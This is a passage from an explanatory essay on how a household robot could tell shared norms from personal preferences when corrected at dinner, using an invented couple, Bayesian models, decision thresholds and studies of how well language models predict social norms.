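He may be deferring to Ana. If he backs her up whatever she says, he would agree whether or not there was a norm, so the robot learns nothing new from his agreement. It learns more if he often contradicts her, and more still if he objects before she does or when she is out.

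Even when Ana is absent, Ben may be passing on her wishes. If he says "Leave it, Ana hates that," he is reporting her preference, which suggests that he wouldn't have minded himself. But the robot shouldn't discount Ben's view just because he learned it from Ana, since people usually learn norms from each other. If he now thinks that plates ought to stay and expects others to leave them, he shares the rule. The robot does need to discount agreement that depends on Ana having just spoken.

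Ana and Ben may also share a preference. If both like to sit over their empty plates, both will stop the robot, so even a dozen independent objections from them wouldn't establish a norm. The robot can learn more from how one of them reacts when the other does something different. If Ben carries his own plate to the kitchen early and Ana doesn't mind, they probably have the same preference but don't expect each other to follow it.

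Even toddlers treat shared and individual ways of acting somewhat differently. In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2019), an adult presented an action either as how "we" do it or as something individual to her. When a puppet acted differently, infants corrected it more often if the adult had presented the action as shared. The researchers describe this as an expectation about a partner, not yet an understanding of a norm that binds a whole group.

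When Ana and Ben eat without guests, the robot does little harm by mistaking their shared preference for a social norm, because it leaves both plates either way. The mistake matters once they have a guest, because Ben's agreement with Ana is no evidence of what the guest wants.

The hardest case to detect is pluralistic ignorance, as in the polite household where each person waits only for the other's sake. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On average, students said they were less comfortable than they thought others were. Over a term, men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had perceived, while women's did not. A mistaken belief about a group can therefore last, and it can change what some members privately think.

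If Ana and Ben are in this position, her correction and his "Yes, leave it" give each of them more evidence for a false belief about the other. On other evenings, each may object without being prompted, and neither gains anything by objecting, so their objections would pass most of the checks for deference or a shared taste.

To uncover the misunderstanding, the robot would have to ask Ana and Ben separately what each would like. If it asked what the household does, they would just repeat the rule. Ben may be franker when Ana isn't there, but he may not want her to hear that he has been humouring her, so the robot would have to keep his answer private. It could instead suggest a change to both of them, such as clearing plates as people finish for one evening. They could then drop the rule without either having to admit that they never cared about it.

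## What is already known about the act

Objections to some acts are likely to express a norm, no matter who objects or how they word it. Suppose Ana says "Don't do that" without giving a reason. If the robot was about to hit the guest, it can be almost certain that Ben would say the same. If it was reaching for the blue mug, Ana is more likely to be speaking for herself, because few people care which mug a robot uses.

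The robot has different priors for the two objections. Suppose, as a guess, that an objection to hitting a guest has a 99% chance of expressing a shared rule, and an objection to using the blue mug has a 5% chance. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of a shared rule would raise the mug's probability to only about 14%. The robot would need three independent pieces of such evidence before a household rule about the mug was more likely than not.

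Clearing a plate early falls somewhere between a social norm and a personal preference. The robot's designers can estimate where by asking people which norms they recognise, or by querying a language model trained on human writing.

### Asking people

Malle and colleagues propose giving a robot a "starting norm base", a collection of its community's norms for the situations it will meet, and refining that collection through feedback. In 2020, Malle and colleagues tested two ways to find out what it should contain.

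In the first experiment, 80 online participants each saw four pictures of scenes such as a library, a beach or a restaurant. They had a minute per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or, in the other version, "not allowed to do here". On average, 77% of participants listed a scene's most popular prescription, meaning something people should do. Agreement fell quickly, and fewer than a quarter listed the tenth most popular. Participants listed about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene.

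Free listing understates agreement because someone who doesn't think of a norm within a minute may still accept it. So in the second experiment, 100 people saw a scene and 14 actions, and pressed a key to say whether each action was prescribed in that scene or, in the other version of the experiment, whether it was prohibited. Half the actions came from the lists made for that scene in the first experiment, and half from the lists made for other scenes.

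| Measure | Prescriptions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Norms listed for only one of the eight scenes | 70 of 80 | 37 of 80 |
| Average number of other scenes for which people listed the same norm | 0.125 | 1.05 |
| How often people accepted a norm in its own scene | 92–93% | Between 70% and 82% |
| How often people accepted a norm from another scene | 48–52% | Between 70% and 82% |

People almost always recognised what they should do in a scene, and they rejected about half of the prescriptions taken from other scenes. They were less reliable about prohibitions, the kind of norm that a "don't" expresses. They missed more of the prohibitions that belonged to a scene and accepted most of those taken from other scenes. The difference in acceptance between a scene's own prohibitions and the borrowed ones was statistically significant, but much smaller than for prescriptions. Some of the borrowed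 prohibitions probably did apply, since an act forbidden in a library is often forbidden in a restaurant too.

If designers asked people whether a robot is "not allowed" to clear plates early, a large majority might say yes, but that answer might tell the designers little about dinner norms. They could instead ask what the robot is supposed to do when one person has finished and the others haven't. That question treats the plate rule as a prescription rather than a prohibition, and people seem to have clearer views about prescriptions.

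A missing prohibition is also weak evidence that an act is allowed. Malle and colleagues point out that the number of possible prohibitions is unlimited. Someone listing the rules of a dining room might leave out both clearing early and juggling the glasses because neither occurred to them.

### Asking a language model

No survey can cover everything a home robot might do, so designers may want a language model to fill the gaps. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can predict social norms in the United States. They combined 37 behaviours, such as singing or chewing gum, with 15 situations, including a family dinner, to make 555 scenarios. The study's 555 American participants each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the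 researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

The model's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings and were off by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants had larger errors. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse than this model, but each was more accurate than at least 98% of participants.

The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average rating while the participants gave their own. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus counts as inaccurate if most people disagree. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are reporting what they think the shared norm is, more than stating their own preference. That may be true of most ratings, but it can't be true of all of them, since Ana could rate early clearing as very inappropriate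 while knowing that nobody else at her table minds.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. GPT-4.5, Claude and Gemini all underestimated how appropriate people find reading in church, perhaps because they treated reading as a private distraction while people thought of hymns and prayers. All four models rated mumbling at the movies as less appropriate than people did, although a mumble may be the most considerate way to talk there. So if a designer asks four models about the plates and they agree, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent opinions.

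A model could make a similar mistake about dinner. Clearing the table is normally helpful, so the model may give "clear a plate at a family dinner" a high rating unless the description mentions that someone is still eating.

### Recognising the situation on video

The robot has to notice for itself that someone is still eating, and models have judged norms less accurately from video than from text. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person video clips. For each question, a model chose the most appropriate next action from five options and then the best justification. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right on 53.7% of the questions, compared with 92.4% for people. More than 70% of the errors the researchers analysed came from poor reasoning about norms, and less than a quarter came from misperceiving the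 scene.

Models can also confuse what someone else is doing with what they should do themselves. A pilot for *EgoGapBench* (2026) added an extra option to 543 *EgoNormia* questions. One model answered 62.6% of the questions correctly when the extra option was a random action from another video, but only 32.4% when it was an action visible in the clip. In the second case, the model chose the visible action about half the time. A robot with this weakness might see the guest stacking plates and conclude that it should do the same.

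*NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer systems on first-person video and found that they often suggested a plausible next action but still struggled to identify the full range of reasonable ones. A model may also fail to apply a norm it has learned. In *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026), three models planning actions in a simulated world followed norms in 24.7% of trials when the norms were unstated and in 63.8% when the models were told the rule.

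### What an average leaves out

Even a perfect prediction of the average rating would not show the robot why people disapprove. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in 10 situations. Participants rated how appropriate the behaviours were and said what someone who disapproved would see as the main problem. They could answer that the behaviour was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate or that it made no sense.

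A low rating can come from any of these concerns, but people may find an act pointless or dislike it without demanding that others avoid it. The obvious complaint about clearing the table early is that it is inconsiderate to whoever is still eating, which suggests a demand that others not do it. Designers could check by asking people whether they would object if someone did it at another person's table.

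An average also doesn't show how much people disagree. A rating of 4.5 out of 9 could mean that everyone is lukewarm about early clearing, or that half the population finds it perfectly fine and the other half finds it outrageous. If everyone is lukewarm, hardly any household would enforce a rule about plates, but if opinion is divided, many would enforce one strictly and many would have no such rule. The robot therefore needs to know how opinions are spread across households.

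### From one society to another

In the 90-society survey, societies that put more weight on individual freedom and care tended to be more permissive overall, but stricter about acts that have bad consequences for others in a particular situation. In the 26 societies with comparable data from about twenty years earlier, norms had generally become more permissive, but people had become stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviours. An old etiquette book may therefore be too strict about some things and too lenient about others.

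Language models don't yet capture these differences well. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the survey's averages for each society. The models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the real averages did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given scenario, as their estimates had an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33 with the survey across societies.

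The models did better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing but 0.07 for talking. The researchers suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour. If so, clearing plates is probably closer to talking than to kissing, and a model's output about how plate-clearing varies between countries deserves little trust.

Asking the models in the local language helped only modestly. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were closest to their own estimates for the United States in three cases out of four, and second closest in the fourth. A designer who doesn't specify where the robot will be used may therefore give it a model's idea of American manners. All four models also rated behaviour as less acceptable on average than people did, which could make a robot too quick to interpret an objection as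 a norm.

The survey is also an imperfect standard, because its samples were not nationally representative and, on average, 70% of the participants in each society were students. But the high share of students doesn't seem to explain the models' poor results, since GPT-5 identified the differences between societies hardly any better when the researchers asked it specifically about university students.

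### From a society to a household

Even if the robot knew the right country, it would still be unsure about Ana and Ben. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, wrote scenarios in which a local norm conflicts with what someone would like to do, such as whether to wait for the host to eat or start while the food is hot. In a study covering five countries, participants agreed with each other least when judging their own culture. The models often matched the majority's choice but not the variation in people's answers, for which the correlation was at most 0.24.

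In some scenarios, both people present preferred to ignore the norm. Most models were then more likely to let them, but Mistral, a small open model, still followed the norm almost every time. A robot using such a model might keep enforcing a national custom that neither Ana nor Ben wanted.

The share of people who support a rule also differs from the share of households that have it. Suppose 60% of adults in Ana's town think plates should stay on the table until everyone has finished. Both partners would think so in 36% of couples if couples formed at random, and in 60% if partners always agreed. The real figure is probably in between, since people who eat together every night influence each other. Even when both partners hold this opinion, that alone doesn't make it a norm in their household.

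### A starting probability for Ana's dinner

Neither survey asked about clearing plates, so the robot's prior has to be a judgement. It can be built from two estimates, both of which assume that Ana has objected.

The first is the chance that she minds about plates in general and not just her own. A reasonable figure is 70%. Waiting for everyone to finish is a familiar piece of table manners, early clearing can make others feel hurried, and there is a guest at the table. The remaining 30% allows for a simple liking for her own plate, since that is the one the robot reached for. (This sets aside practical worries, such as gravy on the tablecloth.)

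The second is the chance that Ben shares the rule if Ana does mind about everyone's plates. This might also be 70%. They have eaten together many times and could have settled on a custom, but people can misjudge each other, and opinions differ even within one culture.

Multiplying the two estimates gives 49% for a household norm. That leaves 21% for a personal normative belief that Ben doesn't share and 30% for a personal preference. Neither estimate is precise, so the robot can round these to 50%, 20% and 30%.

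If each of the two estimates could reasonably be from 50% to 85%, the probability of a household norm could be from 25% to 72%. The first worked example's figure of one in four is at the bottom of that range. Designers should adjust the figures if they know more about the household, for instance if Ana and Ben grew up where a good host clears each plate promptly.

Even odds also make it easier for the robot to change its mind. If it started out 95% sure of a norm and then saw evidence three times as probable without a norm as with one, such as Ben cheerfully handing over his plate while the guest was eating, it would still be 86% sure. If it started at 50%, it would drop to 25%.

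## Combining the cues in a probability model

The robot now has a starting estimate and several kinds of evidence: Ana's wording, her reason and Ben's reaction. To combine them, it has to judge how probable each piece of evidence would be if the household had a norm and if it didn't. Tan and Ong's model of how people reason about trays and litter is a good place to start, because it separates what a group shares from what each person wants.

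### A shared norm and private desires

In the model, an actor either complies with a possible norm or breaks it, and a judge who sees the breach either objects or keeps quiet. When the robot reaches for a plate, it is the actor and Ana is the judge.

N is whether the norm exists. A₁ is what the actor does, and A₂ is what the judge does. D₁ is whether the actor wants to do the act, and D₂ is whether the judge has a wish of their own about the result. N is the same for both people, but each has a separate D. Ben's behaviour is therefore evidence about the same norm as Ana's, but not about what Ana wants.

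Nobody can see N, D₁ or D₂. An observer who has seen both actions can still work out how probable the norm is by adding up over everything the two people might have wanted:

P(N | A₁, A₂) ∝ P(N) × [Σ P(D₁ | N) P(A₁ | D₁, N)] × [Σ P(D₂ | N) P(A₂ | D₂, N)]

The brackets contain one sum for each person. Each sum is the probability that the person would act as they did, averaged over the case where they have the desire and the case where they don't. The observer calculates the right-hand side twice, once assuming the norm exists and once assuming it doesn't, then divides each result by the total of the two.

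This is the formula for Tan and Ong's fully connected model, in which a norm changes both what people want and what they do. They compared it with two simpler models. In the joint effect model, desires don't depend on the norm, so P(D) replaces P(D | N). They liken this to Kant's separation of duty from desire. In the desire mediation model, a norm affects actions only by changing what people want, so P(A | D) replaces P(A | D, N). This resembles Hume's view that only desires move people to act.

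Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana and Ben eat more casually than most couples, so before anyone speaks the robot assigns only a 20% probability to a household norm. It assigns a 50% probability to Ana wanting her own plate left alone, whether or not there is a norm. She objects 60% of the time if there is a norm, a preference or both, and 10% of the time if there is neither. The table covers a hundred dinners at which the robot reaches for her plate.

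| Situation | Dinners | Ana objects |
|---|---|---|
| Household norm, and Ana wants her plate left | 10 | 6 |
| Household norm only | 10 | 6 |
| Ana's wish only | 40 | 24 |
| Neither | 40 | 4 |

Ana objects at 40 of the dinners. The household has the norm at 12 of those 40, so her objection raises the probability of a norm from 20% to 30%. She wants her plate left at 30 of the 40, so it also raises the probability of a private wish from 50% to 75%. As in Tan and Ong's stories, a single objection can't show which of the two caused it.

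The robot can improve its estimate by learning about Ana's wish on another occasion. Suppose it finds that she never minds having her plate taken when she eats alone. That leaves the two rows without the wish, where the household has the norm at 6 of the 10 dinners at which she objects, so the estimate rises to 60%. If she holds on to her plate even when alone, the two rows with the wish remain. The household has the norm at 6 of those 30 dinners, so the estimate drops back to 20%. Statisticians call this drop "explaining away", because once the robot knows that Ana's wish gave her a good reason to object, her objection is no longer evidence of the norm.

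### How people reason about trays and litter

In Tan and Ong's tray story, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray behind while Casey watches. In the littering story, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street and Darcy sees it. For each story, the researchers randomly assigned every participant to one of five sets of questions.

Answers to four of the sets of questions supplied the numbers the models needed. These questions covered, for instance, how likely it was that people should return their trays, whether Casey would want the tray returned if that norm existed, and how likely Casey would be to speak up with or without that wish. In the fifth set, participants said what they would conclude after seeing what the two people did. The researchers could then check whether the models predicted these conclusions from other people's answers to the first four sets.

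The answers to the first four sets already counted against the simpler models. Participants thought people were more likely to want to do something if a norm required it, which the joint effect model rules out. They also thought that two people with the same desire would act differently depending on whether there was a norm, which the desire mediation model rules out. The predictions were less clear-cut. The table gives their correlation with participants' conclusions, including for two models that leave out norms and desires respectively.

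| Model | Tray return | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The tray results are puzzling because the best predictions came from desire mediation, which participants' other answers had contradicted, and a model without norms did as well as the fully connected one. Tan and Ong suggest that participants varied so much in their ratings that they may have had different models in mind. Each correlation was also calculated from only a handful of averaged judgements, so the difference between 0.94 and 0.98 probably means little.

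The littering story distinguishes the models better, perhaps because a prohibition usually conflicts with what the actor wants. After Avery drops the paper, the desire mediation model still gives the norm too high a probability, because it attributes the act to Avery's wish to litter. Averaged over both stories, the fully connected model scores 0.939, only slightly higher than the joint effect model at 0.931 and the desire mediation model at 0.905.

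The norms-only model did worst by far in both stories. A robot that took every objection as a sign of a rule, and never of a personal preference, would reason very differently from the people around it.

If participants are right that norms shape desires, the robot will also have more trouble telling them apart than the hundred dinners suggest. In that example, Ana's wish had nothing to do with the norm. Suppose instead that the norm makes her 80% likely to want her plate left, compared with 50% without it. Learning that she wants it left would then lower the robot's estimate only from 30% to 29%, because her wish might come from the norm.

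The model also doesn't represent personal normative beliefs. If Ana thinks everyone ought to wait and Ben doesn't, she isn't following a shared norm, so the model can only represent her conviction as one of her desires. The dinner example needs to treat such a belief as a separate possibility.

### Adding the cues at dinner

The 30% already accounts for Ana's objection, so the robot can use it as the prior for whatever it learns next. It is lower than the 50% that suited an ordinary household, but still within the plausible range of 25% to 72%. The likelihood ratios below are invented.

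If Ana says only "Don't do that", the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 7. Suppose the ratio is 3 if she says "You don't clear plates while people are eating". The odds then become 9 to 7, and the probability of a household norm rises to 56%.

Now suppose Ben calls out "Leave it" at the same moment as Ana, so he can't be copying her. He would do this 60% of the time if the household has the norm and 15% of the time if only Ana minds, which gives a ratio of 4. This is slightly higher than the 3 for waving the robot away from his own plate, because he has less to gain by protecting Ana's plate. The estimate rises to 84%.

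If Ben instead waits until Ana has spoken and adds "Yes, leave it", he may just be supporting her. He might say this 78% of the time if the norm exists and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, and the estimated probability of a norm reaches 63%.

| What the robot hears | Likelihood ratio | Estimate from a prior of 30% | Estimate from a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: "Don't do that." | 1 | 30% | 50% |
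| Ana: "You don't clear plates while people are eating." | 3 | 56% | 75% |
| The same, and Ben objects independently | 3 × 4 | 84% | 92% |
| The same, and Ben merely defers to Ana | 3 × 1.3 | 63% | 80% |

Ana's wording and Ben's objection provide different information, as the robot can see by dividing "no household norm" into its parts. Suppose the 70% consists of a 28% chance that Ana has a private conviction and a 42% chance that she has a mere preference, about the same proportion as for an ordinary household. Suppose also that she would use the generic sentence 30% of the time when stating a household norm, 16% of the time for a private conviction and 6% of the time for a preference. These figures give the same overall ratio of 3.

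After the generic sentence, the chance of a preference falls from 42% to 16%, but the chance of a private conviction stays at 28%. Ana's wording makes it less likely that she was talking only about her own plate, but no less likely that she is alone in her view. Ben's independent objection then cuts the chance of a private conviction to 10%.

A ratio of 3 for generic wording is generous, because Salvador and colleagues found a smaller difference in Spanish. With a ratio of 2, the robot would reach 46% after Ana's sentence instead of 56%.

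Multiplying ratios also assumes that the cues are independent, both if the norm exists and if it doesn't. Suppose Ana says, "You don't do that, it's rude." She chose "you" and "rude" together to make a single point, so the robot should estimate one ratio for the whole sentence. If it counts each word separately, it will become too confident. If she gives a reason along with the correction, the same ratio should cover that too.

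The ratio for Ben depends on how he and Ana get along. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) studied a similar problem with stories in which two people might share food. It found that observers drew different conclusions from the same action about how much the two people wanted the food, depending on the relationship between them. The robot likewise can't set a ratio for "Yes, leave it" until it knows something about the couple's relationship.

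### What to do about Ben's plate

Suppose Ana is away one evening and Ben finishes while a guest is still eating. The main reason to leave Ben's plate would then be a household norm. The robot can clear the plate, wait or ask.

The best choice depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that breaking a real norm does 5 units of harm and waiting for no reason does 1. If *p* is the probability of the norm, the expected harm is 5*p* from clearing and 1 − *p* from waiting. The two are equal when *p* is one in six, and above that the robot should wait. After a bare "Don't do that", the robot puts the probability at 30%, so it should act as if there were a norm even though it thinks one is unlikely.

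Asking may be better still. Suppose a question carries a penalty of 0.5 because it interrupts the conversation, and the answer always reveals whether the norm exists. If the probability of a norm is 30%, the average penalty is 0.70 for waiting and 1.50 for clearing, so the robot should ask. At 56%, the average penalty for waiting is only 0.44, so the robot should leave the plate without saying anything. With these penalties, asking is best whenever the probability is between 10% and 50%.

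Both conclusions are easily reversed. If Ben's answer were right only 90% of the time, perhaps because he is being polite in front of the guest, the robot's mistakes would still add an expected loss of 0.22. This would bring the total for asking to 0.72, slightly more than for waiting at 30%. But the robot needs to ask only once and can use the answer at every later dinner. At 56%, waiting through two such dinners has an expected loss of 0.88, so asking, at 0.5, would be better if the answer were reliable.

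In their 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues also expect an artificial agent to ask people about their norms, as travellers do in a foreign country. The burden of a question depends on when the agent asks it, though. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), a study of how simulated household agents handle corrections, points out that gathering evidence takes steps and conversation and can have physical consequences. A robot could reduce the burden by asking Ben while he is loading the dishwasher.

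When Ana is at the table, the robot also has to account for the possibility that she has a private conviction. After the generic sentence, there is an 84% chance of a household norm or a private conviction, so waiting is clearly right.

When the robot is deciding whether to enforce the rule, wrongly assuming a norm becomes the more harmful mistake. Suppose the guest starts stacking plates, and the robot could say that people here wait until everyone has finished. If there is no such norm, the robot has scolded a guest for no reason, and the harm might be 5. If there is one and the robot stays silent, the harm might be only 1, because Ben can speak up himself. Given only those two options, the robot should speak only if the probability of the norm is above five in six. If the probability is between 50% and 90%, asking Ben out of the guest's hearing is better than either.

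| Estimate of a household norm | Ben has finished, the guest is eating | The guest starts stacking plates |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Ask Ben | Say nothing |
| 56% | Leave Ben's plate | Ask Ben first |
| 63% | Leave Ben's plate | Ask Ben first |
| 84% | Leave Ben's plate | Ask Ben first |

The robot can therefore be sure enough of a rule to follow it without being sure enough to impose it on anyone else. A robot that stores the rule as "true" or "false" can't make this distinction.

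The robot also can't use the same threshold for every norm. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) extends the idea of shared norms and private desires to simulated groups that pick apples and keep a river clean. Each agent subtracts a penalty for breaking each possible norm, weighted by the norm's probability, from its expected reward, much as the robot does with the plates. Because the number of possible combinations of norms is enormous, the agents use shortcuts. An agent may comply only with norms whose probability passes a threshold, or it may pick a set of norms at random according to their probabilities and comply with those for a while.

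Neither shortcut works well at a dinner table. The researchers counted a norm as learned at 95% probability. A robot that used that threshold would take Ben's plate even after he and Ana had independently objected. A robot that picked at random would leave the plate on 56% of evenings and take it on the rest. It would learn from the complaints, but only by bothering Ben and his guests.

### An interval in place of one number

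A single probability doesn't show how much evidence the robot has. An estimate of 50% could mean that the robot has never seen anyone react to early clearing, or that it has seen fifty people object and fifty not mind. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, distinguish these cases by giving each norm an interval between 0 and 1. They use Dempster-Shafer theory, which combines uncertain evidence without needing a prior.

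The lower end of the interval measures how much of the evidence supports the norm, and the upper end measures how much doesn't contradict it. A narrow interval near 1 means strong evidence for the norm, a narrow one near 0 means strong evidence against it, and a wide one means little evidence either way. Each new piece of evidence moves both ends towards what it indicates. The learner can weight sources by reliability, so the robot could count Ben's view of the household's habits more than the guest's.

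The researchers tested the method with people's judgements of which actions were permissible in a library and in a boardroom. For talking in the library, which 42% of people considered permissible, the learner's interval was 0.27 to 0.64. The learner had no data on drinking in the library, so that interval stayed at the full range of 0 to 1.

A narrow interval can be wrong. A second learner couldn't tell exactly when it had left the library for the boardroom, where everyone considered talking permissible. It counted the observations from the doorway towards both rooms, and so had more data for each. Its interval for talking in the library was narrower, at 0.57 to 0.78, but no longer included the true figure. A robot could make the same mistake by counting what it saw at a neighbour's party as evidence about Ana and Ben.

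In 2020, Malle and colleagues noted that some learners can distinguish widely held norms from one person's preferences by considering how behaviour is distributed across people. But this works only if the evidence comes from different people. In the library test, each piece of evidence was a different participant's set of answers. If the robot counted ten objections from Ana as ten separate pieces of evidence, the interval would narrow around her opinion and make it look like a consensus.

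An interval can be enough for a decision. The plausible range for an ordinary household, 25% to 72%, is entirely above one in six, so the robot should leave Ben's plate rather than clear it. But the range includes 50%, so it isn't enough to decide whether asking a question would be worthwhile.

### Learning from sanctions

Researchers who study groups of software agents have tried a simpler approach, in which an agent looks for whatever tends to happen just before someone gets told off. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2013) simulates a park where agents walk, eat and sometimes litter. When one agent yells at another, an observer recalls the offender's last few actions. After enough incidents, it lists the actions that often came before a sanction as candidate norms.

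This produces false leads. In the researchers' worked example, eating and littering both came before all ten sanctions, so both become candidates. The observer then asks a nearby agent whether each candidate is a norm. Ana's robot might notice that it had crossed the room before every objection, and would have to ask whether crossing the room was the problem.

The researchers distinguish a "p-norm", a personal value that others may not share, from a "g-norm", which an agent infers from what happens in the group. An agent may punish others for breaking its own p-norm, so a punishment doesn't show that the group has a rule. Asking another agent is supposed to help with this, but the simulations show how it can fail.

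In one run, only 4 of 100 agents punished littering, each because of its own p-norm. Everyone adopted the norm after 91 rounds when agents could check a candidate norm only with a punisher, and after 7 rounds when they could also check with anyone who had already adopted it. The researchers present the faster spread as realistic, and it probably is, but most of the agents who confirmed the norm had learned it, directly or indirectly, from the same four punishers. Similarly, if the robot asks the guest whether people here wait, and the guest learned it from Ana an hour ago, the guest's answer only repeats Ana's view.

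The agents' norms also depended on the punishers staying. In another simulation, all the punishers left one of the parks, and the norms against eating and littering disappeared there within about a hundred rounds. The researchers acknowledge that a lack of sanctions may instead mean that everyone accepts the norm, so the robot shouldn't drop the plate rule just because nobody has had to mention it for a month.

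*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) presents a successor that learns from compliance as well as sanctions. It multiplies the odds of each possible norm by a likelihood ratio, as in the dinner example, and allows for people who punish others for their own reasons. In a test with 20 observations, where agents broke the norms 30% of the time, 67% of the plans the learner then chose complied with the real norms, compared with 5% for the earlier sanction-based method. The researchers caution that the norms in the test were of the kind their own method was designed to express.

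The robot's estimate depends heavily on the allowance for personal punishment, which is the probability that someone will sanction an act that breaks no norm. Cranefield and colleagues set it at 1%, and assumed that others would notice 99% of breaches and sanction 99% of those they noticed. With these settings, a sanction is about 98 times as probable if the act breaks a norm as if it doesn't, so a single objection from Ana would raise the robot's estimate that a norm exists from 20% to 96%. But at the hundred dinners, she objected 35% of the time when there was no norm. If the robot used 35% instead of 1%, the same objection would raise its estimate only to 41%. People at home object to many things for personal reasons, so a robot with the original setting would soon mistake many preferences for norms.

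Robots that rely on language models may also lean too heavily on sanctions, learning norms mainly by breaking them and offending people. *NormGym* (2026), which tests how such models learn norms by interacting with others, found that the models' beliefs improved most after they broke a norm themselves, less after they saw others break one, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. The models learned mostly at the start and made little progress afterwards, even though they kept receiving sanctions. People doing the same task reported learning mainly from watching others, or from both watching and their own experience.

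Learning only from what people do, as Oldenburg and Tan's agents do without receiving sanctions, has its own problems. After 300 steps in a group with five norms, a newcomer had learned 83% of them, but only 32% of the norms it was confident about were real. Some of the false norms were about situations that never came up. For example, the other agents kept the river clean, so the newcomer concluded that nobody was allowed to move when the river was very dirty. It also tended to miss a real obligation to pay whoever had cleaned the river, because the agent who owed the payment had trouble catching up with the cleaner.

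### What Ana alone can't settle

Suppose the robot spends a year with Ana and hardly sees Ben. It could learn whether she cares about other people's plates, how strongly she feels, and whether she thinks Ben agrees. But if she thought he agreed, she would say "We always wait" just as often, and in the same tone, whether or not he actually did.

This limits what the robot can learn from Ana. If she is right four times out of five when she thinks Ben shares a rule, nothing she says can justify an estimate above 80% for a household norm, however often she repeats it. If the robot treated each repetition as independent evidence, three generic corrections, each with a ratio of 3, would raise its estimate from 30% to 92%.

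The models of shared norms avoid this ceiling by assuming that norms are shared. Tan and Ong's model contains one norm that applies to everybody, so any behaviour of Ana's that her desires can't explain counts as evidence of a rule for the whole group. Oldenburg and Tan go further and have each agent assume that all the others already know the norms for certain. They admit that this may be inaccurate, but it spares each agent from working out what everyone else believes. The shortcut is reasonable in a large group whose members mostly share their norms, but in a household of two the robot can't assume that Ben shares the rule, because that is what it needs to find out.

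The robot could instead keep a separate estimate for each person. In *Reading the Room* (2026), a language model playing a newcomer considers each of the other agents in turn. It records what that agent seems to believe the norm is, and whether the agent is teaching or enforcing it weakly, strongly or not at all. If the robot did this, it would have a full entry for Ana and a nearly empty one for Ben, so it could tell what information it lacked. But the newcomer learns from its instructions that the other agents know the norm, and Ana's robot has no such assurance.

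Ana's corrections also can't show how far beyond the household a rule extends. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* investigates whether people infer which groups a norm applies to from evidence, rather than from an inborn bias against outsiders. To infer this from evidence, the robot would have to see how people from outside the household behave and how others react to them. Ana can say which group she has in mind, but her claims about its other members are again only her beliefs.

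In the household, the missing evidence is easy to get. Suppose a year of Ana's corrections has raised the robot's estimate that the norm exists to the 80% ceiling. One evening Ben finishes first and cheerfully hands the robot his plate while the guest is still eating. If he would do this three times as often without the norm as with it, the estimate drops to 57%.

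## How robots and assistants store, apply and query corrections

When Ben hands over his plate, the robot can revise its estimate of a household norm only if it has kept a record of who objected, what they said and who agreed. Current systems tend to lose part of that record. Some turn a correction into changes to a few numbers, some store it under one person's name, and some need people to write the shared rules beforehand.

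### Corrections as changes to a reward function

Many robots learn from corrections by adjusting a reward function. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, give the example of a robot arm that carries coffee past a laptop. The robot scores each possible path as R = θ · φ, where φ lists features of the path, such as how much of it runs over the laptop. The weights in θ, which only the user knows, set how much each feature matters.

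If the user pushes the arm away from the laptop, the robot assumes that the new path has a higher reward than its own. A standard rule then adjusts the weights:

θ(new) = θ(old) + α × [φ(corrected path) − φ(original path)]

The learning rate α sets how much a correction changes the weights. In an invented example, the laptop feature is 0.6 on the robot's path and 0.1 on the corrected one. With a learning rate of 1, the laptop's weight falls by 0.5, so the robot will keep the coffee further from the laptop next time.

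Losey and O'Malley call the weights "user-specific" because they encode one person's preferences and vary between users. Their method adds a measure of how sure the robot is about each weight. A push away from the laptop may also move the cup away from a nearby table, so the robot can be confident about the laptop while unsure about the table. This measure covers only the current user's preferences, and the method has no variable for whether other people share them or which people a rule binds.

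At dinner, Ana's objection would lower the weight on clearing plates early, whether she was voicing a taste, a conviction or a household rule. A separate set of weights for Ben would show whether he also dislikes early clearing, but not whether he and Ana expect each other to avoid it. Malle and colleagues say reward functions blur this distinction.

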